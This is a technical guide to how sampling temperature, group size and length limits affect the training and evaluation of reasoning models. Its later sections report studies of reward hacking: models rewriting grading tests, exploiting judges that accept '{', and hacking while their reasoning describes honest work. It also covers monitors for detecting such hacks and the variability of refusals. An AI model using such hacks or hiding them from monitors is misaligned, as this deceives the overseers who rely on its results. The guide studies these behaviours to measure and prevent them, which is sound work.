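A low temperature isn't always best for serving, though. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a study of temperature at inference time, notes that some tasks work best with nearly deterministic sampling while others benefit from more exploration. A coding tool that writes 50 programs and keeps one that passes the tests needs variety for much the same reason GRPO does.

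### Training and serving settings in open models

Providers of reasoning models usually suggest temperatures from 0.6 to 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). The table compares training and serving settings for three released models and one research model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained the research model from Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

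| Model | Training temperature | Longest training limit | Recommended or standard test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS-4B | 1.4, then 1.45 and 1.5 | 52K | T = 1.4, top-k 20, 90,000 tokens |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 | 0.85 did best in its comparison | 32K | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95, 32K |
| Qwen3-4B research model | not listed | not listed | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95, 8K |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not given on NVIDIA's model page | not given | T = 1.0, top-p 0.95 |

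POLARIS is unusual in keeping its serving temperature close to its training temperature. Zhang and colleagues don't list their rollout temperature, but they left unlisted settings at the defaults of their training library, verl, so it was probably 1.0, the default in most such libraries.

NVIDIA's page for *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends serving settings but doesn't describe the training sampler. DeepSeek's report mentions top-p truncation with token-set replay during training. Serving a model trained this way without top-p could therefore produce tokens that were never sampled during training.

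### Relative temperature

Suppose the learner divides its logits by the training temperature $T_{\text{train}}$. Training then improves the distribution $q = \text{softmax}(z/T_{\text{train}})$. Serving the same logits at $T_{\text{serve}}$ gives each token the probability

$$\frac{q_v^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u q_u^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{T_{\text{serve}}}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

The ratio $\tau$ is the *relative temperature*. For a model trained at 1.4 and served at 0.6, it is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, so the deployed model behaves as if it were sampling at a temperature of 0.43 from the distribution that training optimized. For a model trained at 1.0 and served at 0.6, the ratio is 0.6. For POLARIS-4B, the ratio of the recommended serving temperature to the temperature in the last training stage is 0.93.

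In the four-token example, the sampler draws "Wait" 7.3% of the time at the training temperature of 1.4 and 0.8% of the time at the serving temperature of 0.6. If a solution has 20 such positions, 78% of responses include at least one "Wait" during training, but only 16% do during serving. Lowering the temperature reduces accuracy if those pauses catch real mistakes, but raises it if most unlikely tokens are themselves mistakes. Finding out which happens requires a test, because these percentages only measure how far serving has moved from training.

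If the learner doesn't divide the logits by the temperature, training doesn't exactly optimize the policy at any single temperature, so the ratio has no such simple meaning.

### How trained models respond to temperature

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Above a temperature of 1.0, the base model became less coherent and performed worse, while the trained model's performance stayed fairly stable. Training tends to widen logit gaps, which would explain the difference.

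The main tests sampled both the base and trained models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, where each did well. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models had higher pass@$k$ at large $k$. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at $k = 128$.

Sampling at the same temperature doesn't give the base and trained models the same variety. On AMC23, a set of contest problems, the trained model's entropy at 0.6 was 0.22, less than half the base model's 0.47. Its attempts might have solved fewer problems only because 0.6 was too low for it. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which took 0.9 on AMC23. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the deficit.

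Matching average entropy is a rough control, because a higher temperature adds randomness everywhere, including at positions where only one continuation is right. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that better-placed randomness can achieve more. At each position, their decoder compares the most likely token of the base model with that of the trained model. Where the two agree, it samples from the base model at 0.6. Where they differ, at about 4% of positions, it uses the trained model's choice. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this gave:

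| Decoder | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model at 0.6 | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model at 0.6 | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The combined decoder kept nearly all the gain in accuracy and solved about seven more problems than the trained model at $k = 256$. It has to run both models for every token, so it is more useful for research than for serving.

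Changing the trained model's temperature did not produce the same gain. With top-p fixed at 0.95, Zhang and colleagues measured a pass@256 of 58.3% at T = 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The model solved only three or four more problems at 0.6 than at the other two temperatures. Their comparison of the trained model with the combined decoder on the same problems had a 95% interval of about five points either way, so this sweep is probably too imprecise to show whether 0.6 is better than 0.4 or 0.8. If the model was trained at 1.0, the sweep also ended below the training temperature.

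The training objective can change which serving temperature works best. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to be more confident in their own tokens, without rewarding correct answers. Ten training steps on one unlabelled problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 53.0 to 78.8. These models' average score on four mathematics benchmarks fell consistently as the serving temperature rose, while models trained with reward often improved.

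Gao and colleagues suggest that entropy minimization strengthens tokens that were already likely, which makes greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) work well. They also suggest that reward raises useful but unlikely tokens only to middle ranks, where a sampler needs a higher temperature to reach them. Zhang and colleagues' decoder is evidence against the claim about reward, at least for Qwen3-4B. It used only the trained model's top choices and still recovered about 90% of the accuracy gain, so training had already moved many useful tokens to first place.

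### Problems that a single temperature misses

Average accuracy can hide differences between temperatures. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) sampled Qwen3-4B 1,024 times per AIME 2025 problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and once at temperature 0. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. But the model solved 60.0% of the problems at least once at T = 0.6, and 73.3% across all temperatures combined.

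The pooled figure also used about twelve times as many samples. To check whether that explained the gain, the researchers drew 13,312 samples per problem at a single temperature, 0.7. The extra samples solved no new problems once an AI judge had removed lucky guesses. Pooling samples from several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems than this did, a gain of 6.7 points.

Some apparent temperature preferences could be chance. On one problem, 2 of 1,024 samples were correct at T = 0.7 and none were at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 samples would include no correct ones about 13% of the time. A team that reports pass@k should include several temperatures, but it needs many more samples before concluding that a particular problem requires one of them.

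### Repetition at low temperature

A user who wants reproducible answers may set the temperature to 0, which can trap a reasoning model in a loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, sampled open models 20 times per AIME problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, though at very different rates:

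| Model | Share of responses that loop at low temperature |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the model that OpenThinker3 imitates | 4% |

Hard problems made this worse. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues propose that models repeat themselves partly because the next useful step is harder to learn than a harmless repetition. Suppose a teacher model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. A student that can't tell the right step from four plausible alternatives spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most likely single action, so greedy decoding chooses it. The student then faces much the same choice and restates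 the fact again. Each repetition also raises the probability the student assigns to continuing the pattern.

Loops largely disappear at higher temperatures, but the student model still assigns the right step a probability of only 14%, so it takes longer to make progress. OpenThinker3's responses remained substantially longer than its teacher's even at temperatures where it rarely looped.

Most of the models in this table learned by imitation, but the result also matters for reinforcement learning, where a reward can penalize only loops that appear in rollouts. A run at T = 1.0 may contain almost none of the loops that greedy decoding would enter, so training does little to discourage them directly. A low loop rate in the training log is therefore no evidence that the deployed model will avoid loops at temperature 0.

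### Serving beyond the training length

A deployed model can also have a higher output limit than it had in training. In the earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues, raising the limit to 64K tokens, twice the training limit, improved the better version of AceReason by at most 1.6 points, so most of its answers evidently didn't need the extra length.

The extra length mattered much more for POLARIS-4B. Its starting model, Qwen3-4B, was pre-trained with a context of 32K tokens. Reinforcement learning allowed responses of up to 52K tokens, but fewer than 10% of training responses reached that limit, so the model had little practice at such lengths. An and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 60 AIME problems and found that only 26% of the responses longer than 32K tokens were correct.

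An and colleagues then applied YaRN, a method that requires no retraining and rescales how the model encodes each token's position, so that late positions look more like those in pre-training. With a scaling factor of 1.5, accuracy on the long responses rose to over 50%. YaRN normally adjusts the model's attention as well, but they left that part out because it made long reasoning worse.

Long responses tend to come from hard problems, so position alone doesn't explain the original 26%. The responses longer than 32K with YaRN also may not come from the same problems as those without it. The overall scores are a better guide. Performance levelled off at a limit of about 64K without YaRN, but kept improving toward 96K with it.

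An and colleagues warn that POLARIS-4B may score below the original Qwen3-4B if the limit on response length is too small, because training made its responses much longer. They recommend testing with a limit of at least 64K tokens. Someone who compared the two models at a short limit could conclude that training had made the model worse at mathematics, when the model mainly needed more tokens to finish.

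### Refusals and other safety results

Many safety tests ask each harmful question once. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four instruction-tuned models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label:

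| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Even at temperature 0, small differences in GPU arithmetic can change a response, and the judge's labels are also somewhat inconsistent. They matched a second judge's labels 89% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. The rise in these rates with temperature is more reliable, since the same judge labelled the responses at every temperature.

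Average compliance, however, was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0%, so a test that reported only the average would make the least consistent setting look the safest. Larsen suspects that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance. Consistency also varied by type of request. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, labels were unstable for 89% of copyright-related prompts and for none of the 15 about self-harm.

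For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen recommends one response per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That many responses are enough to find the model's usual behaviour but not to rule out a rare failure. If a model complies with a dangerous request 2% of the time, five test responses would all be refusals 90% of the time, but a user who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. The 64% is calculated in the same way as pass@k, with compliance in place of a correct solution.

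Larsen did not vary how the models were trained, so it remains unknown whether a hotter training sampler makes refusals less stable.

Researchers who study a model's written reasoning often use greedy decoding because it is easier to reproduce. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used it to show that additional reasoning text doesn't necessarily contribute to the answer, then checked two configurations at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning became 20% longer while its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. In the other configuration, a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model gave the same answer in all three samples for 93% of problems. Both results fit the original finding, but they are indirect evidence because length and agreement don't measure what each step contributes. The check also covered only 60 problems per configuration.

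### An evaluation grid

Suppose a team's last training stage used a temperature of 1.2, no truncation and a 16K-token limit, with a learner that divides its logits by the temperature. The team plans to serve the model at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and a 32K limit. It will let users choose any temperature from 0 to 1.5, turn top-p off, and lower the limit to 4K.

The team tests the training settings, the serving settings and the ends of the range that users can select. It uses 500 mathematics problems and 500 harmful prompts, with ten responses to each. These figures are invented:

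| Condition | Temperature (relative) | Top-p | Limit | Accuracy | Loops | Unfinished | Harmful prompts with any compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.2 (1.0) | off | 16K | 63% | 0.2% | 7% | 5% |
| Serving | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.95 | 32K | 67% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Lowest temperature | 0 (0) | off | 32K | 61% | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| Highest temperature | 1.5 (1.25) | off | 32K | 44% | 0.4% | 9% | 6% |
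| Shortest limit | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.95 | 4K | 35% | 0.5% | 52% | 3% |

The serving settings scored four points higher than the training settings, but the two rows differ in temperature, truncation and length limit. Running the serving settings with a 16K limit would separate the effect of length from that of temperature and truncation. If accuracy then dropped to 64%, the longer limit would account for most of the gain.

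At temperature 0, nearly all of the unfinished responses are loops. The team could raise the minimum temperature to 0.3 and test again, since a little randomness may prevent most of them. Accuracy falls by 19 points between temperatures 1.2 and 1.5, so the training temperature is a sensible maximum. The 4K row shows that this limit is too short for the model's answers, so the team should either raise the minimum limit or train a version that writes shorter answers.

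Users can also combine settings. A model sampled at temperature 0 with a 4K limit may behave differently than it does with either setting alone, so the team should try such combinations on a smaller set of problems.

The safety results in the last column need a separate decision. Testing only at the serving settings would find 15 harmful prompts that the model sometimes answers, while testing at the highest temperature finds 30. Ten responses at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so the 2% figure there reflects little more than one attempt per prompt. As long as users can select a temperature of 1.5, the team should judge the product's safety by the 6% figure and sample the prompts that produced it many more than ten times each.

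## Checking which behaviours have changed

An evaluation grid describes one finished model. It can't show whether a training setting caused the results, because the model might have behaved the same way under other settings. To find out, a team has to compare runs with different settings, and accuracy alone can miss important differences between them. Four other behaviours are worth measuring separately: the variety of solutions, reward hacking, the readability of the reasoning, and when the model stops.

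### Variety of solutions

If the sampler rarely leaves the model's preferred approach, training has little else to reinforce, and the model may lose approaches it could once use. Yue and colleagues made this a prominent concern in 2025 by reporting the crossover described earlier, in which their trained models beat the base models at pass@1 but lost to them at large $k$. It appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that training makes the base model's existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't add new ones. Part of their evidence is that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems.

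Lucky guesses probably explain little of the result, although a base model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

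Zhang and colleagues object to how people interpret pass@k. Their trained model led its base model by more than eight points up to $k = 64$, but the lead was gone by $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, their combined decoder, described earlier, still beat the trained model. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole response gave no such gain (61.5% pass@256). Training had therefore taught the model useful choices that its pass@256 didn't reflect. This doesn't prove that the base model could never have found the same solutions.

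A third objection is that a run that ends early might show only the loss of behaviours. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes training as a stage of exploitation followed by a stage of exploration. However, the paper varies temperature and group size only in a small simulated policy, which can't settle the question for language models.

The evidence on whether broader sampling prevents the loss is thin. Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, which improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. If the number of prompts stayed the same, the model with larger groups also trained on four times as many responses. Liu and colleagues argue in *BroRL* that the apparent limits of this kind of training sometimes come from sampling too few responses. However, their main results are pass@1 scores for a model that had already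 been through long reinforcement learning, so they don't test whether larger groups preserve the base model's coverage.

The closest evidence on temperature is the small-model experiment by Zhuang and colleagues. Training at a fixed temperature of 1.0 or 1.2 raised pass@256 on AIME 2025, so training doesn't always reduce coverage. But the results at the two temperatures differed by only about half a problem out of 30.

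Changing the objective has had larger effects. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained with standard methods scored below an eight-billion-parameter base model at large $k$. Their method, ROVER, which replaces the usual update with one based on the value of random continuations, stayed above the base model. Its average pass@256 on three contests was 16.8 points higher than that of the best standard method. ROVER also kept entropy higher, but because it changes the whole update, the result doesn't show what a higher sampling temperature or a larger group would do.

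To measure variety, a team should draw the same number of responses from the starting model and from each trained model. With $n$ responses to a problem, of which $c$ are correct, the unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct responses out of 512, this gives a pass@256 of 75%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/512 into the earlier formula, which underestimates pass@256 on average, gives only 63%. The team should also read the correct responses to problems that a model almost never solves, since a few lucky guesses can raise pass@256 a lot.

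### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting the tests that grade a program. Training can reinforce a hack only after some rollout contains it. If a hack has probability 0.001 per rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of $G$ rollouts is $1 - 0.999^G$, which is 0.8% for a group of 8 and 40% for a group of 512.

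At a fixed budget, this difference doesn't make the hack appear any sooner. A step with 1,024 rollouts has a 64% chance of containing it, whether they form 128 groups of 8 or two groups of 512. Group size can still affect how strongly the update reinforces the hack, because GRPO gives a lone success a larger advantage in a larger group. If the hack is the only rewarded response in its group, the update reinforces it 8.5 times as strongly in a group of 512 as in a group of 8, given the same total number of rollouts and a loss averaged over all of them. Most of this difference disappears if the model also solves the problem honestly one time in ten, because the advantages are then about 2.1 in a group of 8 and 3.0 in a group of 512.

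Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which hack takes hold first when a language model judges the answers. Such judges sometimes accept a single "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. For each hack, they define its *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

A hack's exposure is $Npa$, the expected number of times it is rewarded per step, where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the probability that the model produces the hack, and $a$ is the probability that the judge accepts it. In all 12 of the study's main runs where a hack took hold, the hack with the highest exposure took hold first. Doubling a hack's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it took hold.

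If the formula holds for $N$ as well, doubling the group size with the same number of prompts should make hacking start earlier, while regrouping the same responses should have no effect through exposure. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this, because every run used 32 groups of eight. They also had to fine-tune the hacks into the model first. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained a hack, and control runs showed no hacking within 300 steps.

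Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments with hacks that occur naturally. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run:

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
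| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

The three lowest shares correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses, so they are rough estimates. A starting rate of a few in a thousand clearly gave little protection here, but results from a handful of words can't establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is rare enough to be safe. With 128 responses per step, "copper" had an exposure of only 0.4, whereas no hack with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher, which may explain the difference, but the result is still a reason not to treat 1.92 as a general safety threshold.

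Prompt difficulty also matters. Lyu and colleagues saw hacks spread only on hard prompts, where an accepted hack received about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy ones. Prime Intellect found that hacking could also spread when the visible task was too easy. In its setup, the hidden word added reward to an already good response, whereas a false answer to an easy mathematics problem gets no more reward than a true one. A tight length limit makes problems harder to solve without hacking, so it might favour short hacks, but neither study varied the limit.

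Only one of these studies varied the group size. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let the model write the function used to test its own code. The study compared 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt, with ten runs each, and found that more responses could make hacking start earlier. The number of prompts per step apparently stayed at 16, so the largest groups also produced four times as many responses per step as the smallest. The result supports the idea that more sampling finds hacks in fewer steps, but it doesn't show that larger groups are riskier at equal compute.

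None of these studies compared training temperatures. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested two other ways to encourage exploration. Prompts that asked the agent to explore delayed a hack without preventing it, and an entropy bonus didn't solve the problem either. A higher temperature makes hacks built from unlikely tokens more common, but it also changes how often legitimate attempts succeed, so finding the net effect requires a separate experiment.

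Before training, the team can sample the starting model to estimate how often it produces each known hack. If a hack appears in one of every 1,000 responses on average, the team needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate the rates of rarer hacks by steering the model toward them and correcting for the steering, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

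During training, the team needs a second check that doesn't affect the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that makes this easy. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the files that define and test the problem. Checking the arithmetic against the original problem exposes every hack.

A gap between training reward and test accuracy is weaker evidence of reward hacking. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) describes a GRPO run whose test accuracy dropped from about 75% to 58% while training accuracy stayed high, and calls this reward hacking. But the paper explains the gap by saying that the model did well under the training sampler but not under the test sampler, which can happen without reward hacking.

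### Readability of the reasoning

A length limit could make written reasoning less informative. Suppose a model writes, "The tests check only two cases, so I'll return those two values." The sentence uses about 15 tokens and doesn't affect whether the tests pass, so training with the limit might remove it before removing anything the model needs to produce the answer. But the limit might also remove padding and make the reasoning easier to follow.

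The length-limit experiments covered earlier compared accuracy and token counts, which don't show whether length pressure makes reasoning less complete or harder to monitor. A model can use half the tokens because it repeats itself less or because it leaves out steps a reader needs.

Training choices other than sampling settings can affect whether a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a penalty for drifting from a reference model learned to hack the reward while their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. That penalty isn't a sampling setting, so the result is only a reason to test whether sampling settings have a similar effect.

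A team could train the same model with 8K and 16K token limits on tasks with a known loophole, then sample both versions with a 32K limit and check how many hacks a monitor catches from the reasoning alone. The team should set the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flags the same share of honest responses from each version, say 1%, because a monitor can catch more hacks just by flagging more responses. The team should also ask readers to fill in the steps between randomly chosen lines of correct solutions, which tests whether the reasoning is complete without involving hacks.

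If the monitor catches 80% of hacks from the 16K version and 60% from the 8K version, the limit may be responsible for the gap, but the two versions may also hack in different ways. Khalifa and colleagues found that one model almost always rewrote the test file, while another changed the target number to one it could reach. The team can check for this by comparing detection rates within each type of hack.

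A second measurement works even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention a loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cuts the reasoning short at several points, makes the model answer, and scores how early it can earn the reward. During GRPO training, this score rose sharply when a model began to exploit a loophole and fell for a model that didn't. A tighter length limit could also raise the score by making reasoning more compact in solutions that don't use a loophole, so the team needs scores from such solutions under each limit.

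### Stopping too early or too late

A model can rush to an answer, give up on a problem it could solve, or fail to stop. The length limit and the scoring of over-length responses affect these behaviours most directly. A tight limit can encourage quick guesses, and dropping unfinished responses can encourage the model to run on. Skywork's masking experiment is the clearest controlled evidence on failing to stop. The comparisons of length limits show shorter responses and lower accuracy on hard problems, but they don't show whether the model rushed or lacked the skill to solve them.

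Group size has a less obvious effect on when a model stops. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained a model with GRPO using 8, 12 or 16 responses per prompt. Average response length stayed between 5,300 and 5,800 tokens, and final accuracy was between 15.3% and 15.6%. This suggests small changes in group size matter little, but an average can hide responses that are too short on some problems and too long on others.

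The team should therefore sort responses to easy and hard problems separately into those that finish with a correct answer, finish with a wrong one, decline to answer, loop, or reach the token limit without looping. A version that uses fewer tokens on problems both versions solve is usually more efficient, but if it uses fewer on problems that only the other version solves, it may be stopping too early.

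A team can test whether a model stops too soon by taking wrong answers that ended well before the length limit, removing the final answer, and letting the model continue. If, for example, this corrects 18% of the wrong answers from a model trained with a 4K limit and 7% from one trained with a 16K limit, the 4K model probably stops too soon. The team should also run the test on correct answers, because interrupting a model can damage good solutions. When Zhang and colleagues forced a base model to write "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Because a model can write "Wait" without improving its answers, counting the word is a poor measure of whether the model checks its work.

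For agents, the equivalent test is to restore the environment to its state when the agent stopped and give the agent more turns. Episodes that ended at a turn limit belong in a separate category, since the agent didn't end them itself.

### Comparing two runs

To attribute a change to a sampling setting, a team needs runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in that setting. Small differences in training before the checkpoint can change the result. Khalifa and colleagues found that two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. Several others learned to hack within 100 steps after fine-tuning on data in which about 1.2% of examples contained hacks.

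Runs with different group sizes are easy to match for compute. Runs with 128 groups of 8 and 32 groups of 32 both use 1,024 responses per step, and they can use the same learning rate. Temperature and length limits change how many tokens each response uses, so those runs should stop after the same number of generated tokens. The team should also decide on the final checkpoint in advance, because choosing each run's best checkpoint by test score favours whichever setting's scores fluctuate more between checkpoints.

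The team should then evaluate every model with the same sampling settings. In *Countdown-Code*, one model's hacking rate was 96% with greedy decoding and 85% at a temperature of 1. Evaluating one run with greedy decoding and another at a temperature of 1 could therefore create an 11-point difference unrelated to training. Since the same temperature can affect two trained models differently, the team should repeat the comparison at a second temperature.

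The number of seeds needed depends on the behaviour. For each recipe, Deng and colleagues divided ten *SimHack* runs into two sets of five and compared the median step at which half of the responses were hacks. The medians differed by 24% on average across recipes, and by 45% for one recipe. With five seeds, it is therefore easy to miss a moderate change in when hacking starts. Sampling more test responses doesn't help, because the variation comes from training.

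Suppose a team trains four seeds with each group size and gets these invented results:

| Measurement | 128 groups of 8 | 32 groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@256 | 70, 71, 72, 73% | 74, 75, 76, 77% |
| Responses before half are hacks (thousands) | 140, 165, 210, 250 | 120, 155, 190, 230 |
| Hacks the monitor catches | 78, 80, 81, 84% | 77, 79, 80, 83% |
| Wrong answers corrected by continuing | 8, 9, 10, 12% | 8, 9, 10, 11% |

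Every run with larger groups has a higher pass@256 than every run with smaller ones. If group size had no effect, there would be a 2 in 70 (2.9%) chance of all the runs at one setting scoring higher than all the runs at the other. With three seeds per setting instead of four, the chance would be 10%, so even a complete separation would be weak evidence.

However, the team made four comparisons, so the chance that at least one separates by luck could be as high as 11%. The team should either name pass@256 as the main measurement before training or use five seeds per setting, which would lower the chance to about 3%. The median onset of hacking differs by only 8%, well within the variation between runs with the same settings. If the team wants to choose a group size based on when hacking starts, it needs more seeds.
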